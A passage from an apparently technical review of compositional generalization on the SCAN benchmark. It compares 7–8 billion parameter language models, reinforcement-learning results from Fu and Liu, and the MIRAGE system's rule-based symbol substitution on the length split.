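The language models scored below the best GRU despite having 7 to 8 billion parameters. Several scores in the table are close to 20 percent, about what a model would get if it solved all the test commands without the unseen "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" pattern and none of the commands with it. Fu and Liu report that accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer, but they do not break down the results by pattern, so they do not show whether this happened.

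Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more likely to choose answers they could already produce. In a separate test, Fu and Liu drew ten answers per command. At least one was correct for 23.8 percent of commands with the supervised model and 24.4 percent with the best reinforcement-learning version. With a single answer, the figures were 11.0 and 23.9 percent.

MIRAGE avoids writing a long output in one pass. Its Transformer receives the rules of the grammar and resolves one level of the command at a time. After each pass, a program replaces every resolved phrase with a single symbol and stores what the symbol stands for. At the end, it expands the symbols into the full action sequence. The Transformer therefore never has to count through 48 actions, but the system depends on accurate rules. When Noviello and colleagues introduced small errors into the rules, accuracy on the full SCAN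 task fell from 99.6 percent to below 0.1 percent. MIRAGE's success on the length split is compatible with the claim that a step code harms extrapolation, but it doesn't test that claim, because the program handles the part of the task for which a recurrent decoder would need to count.
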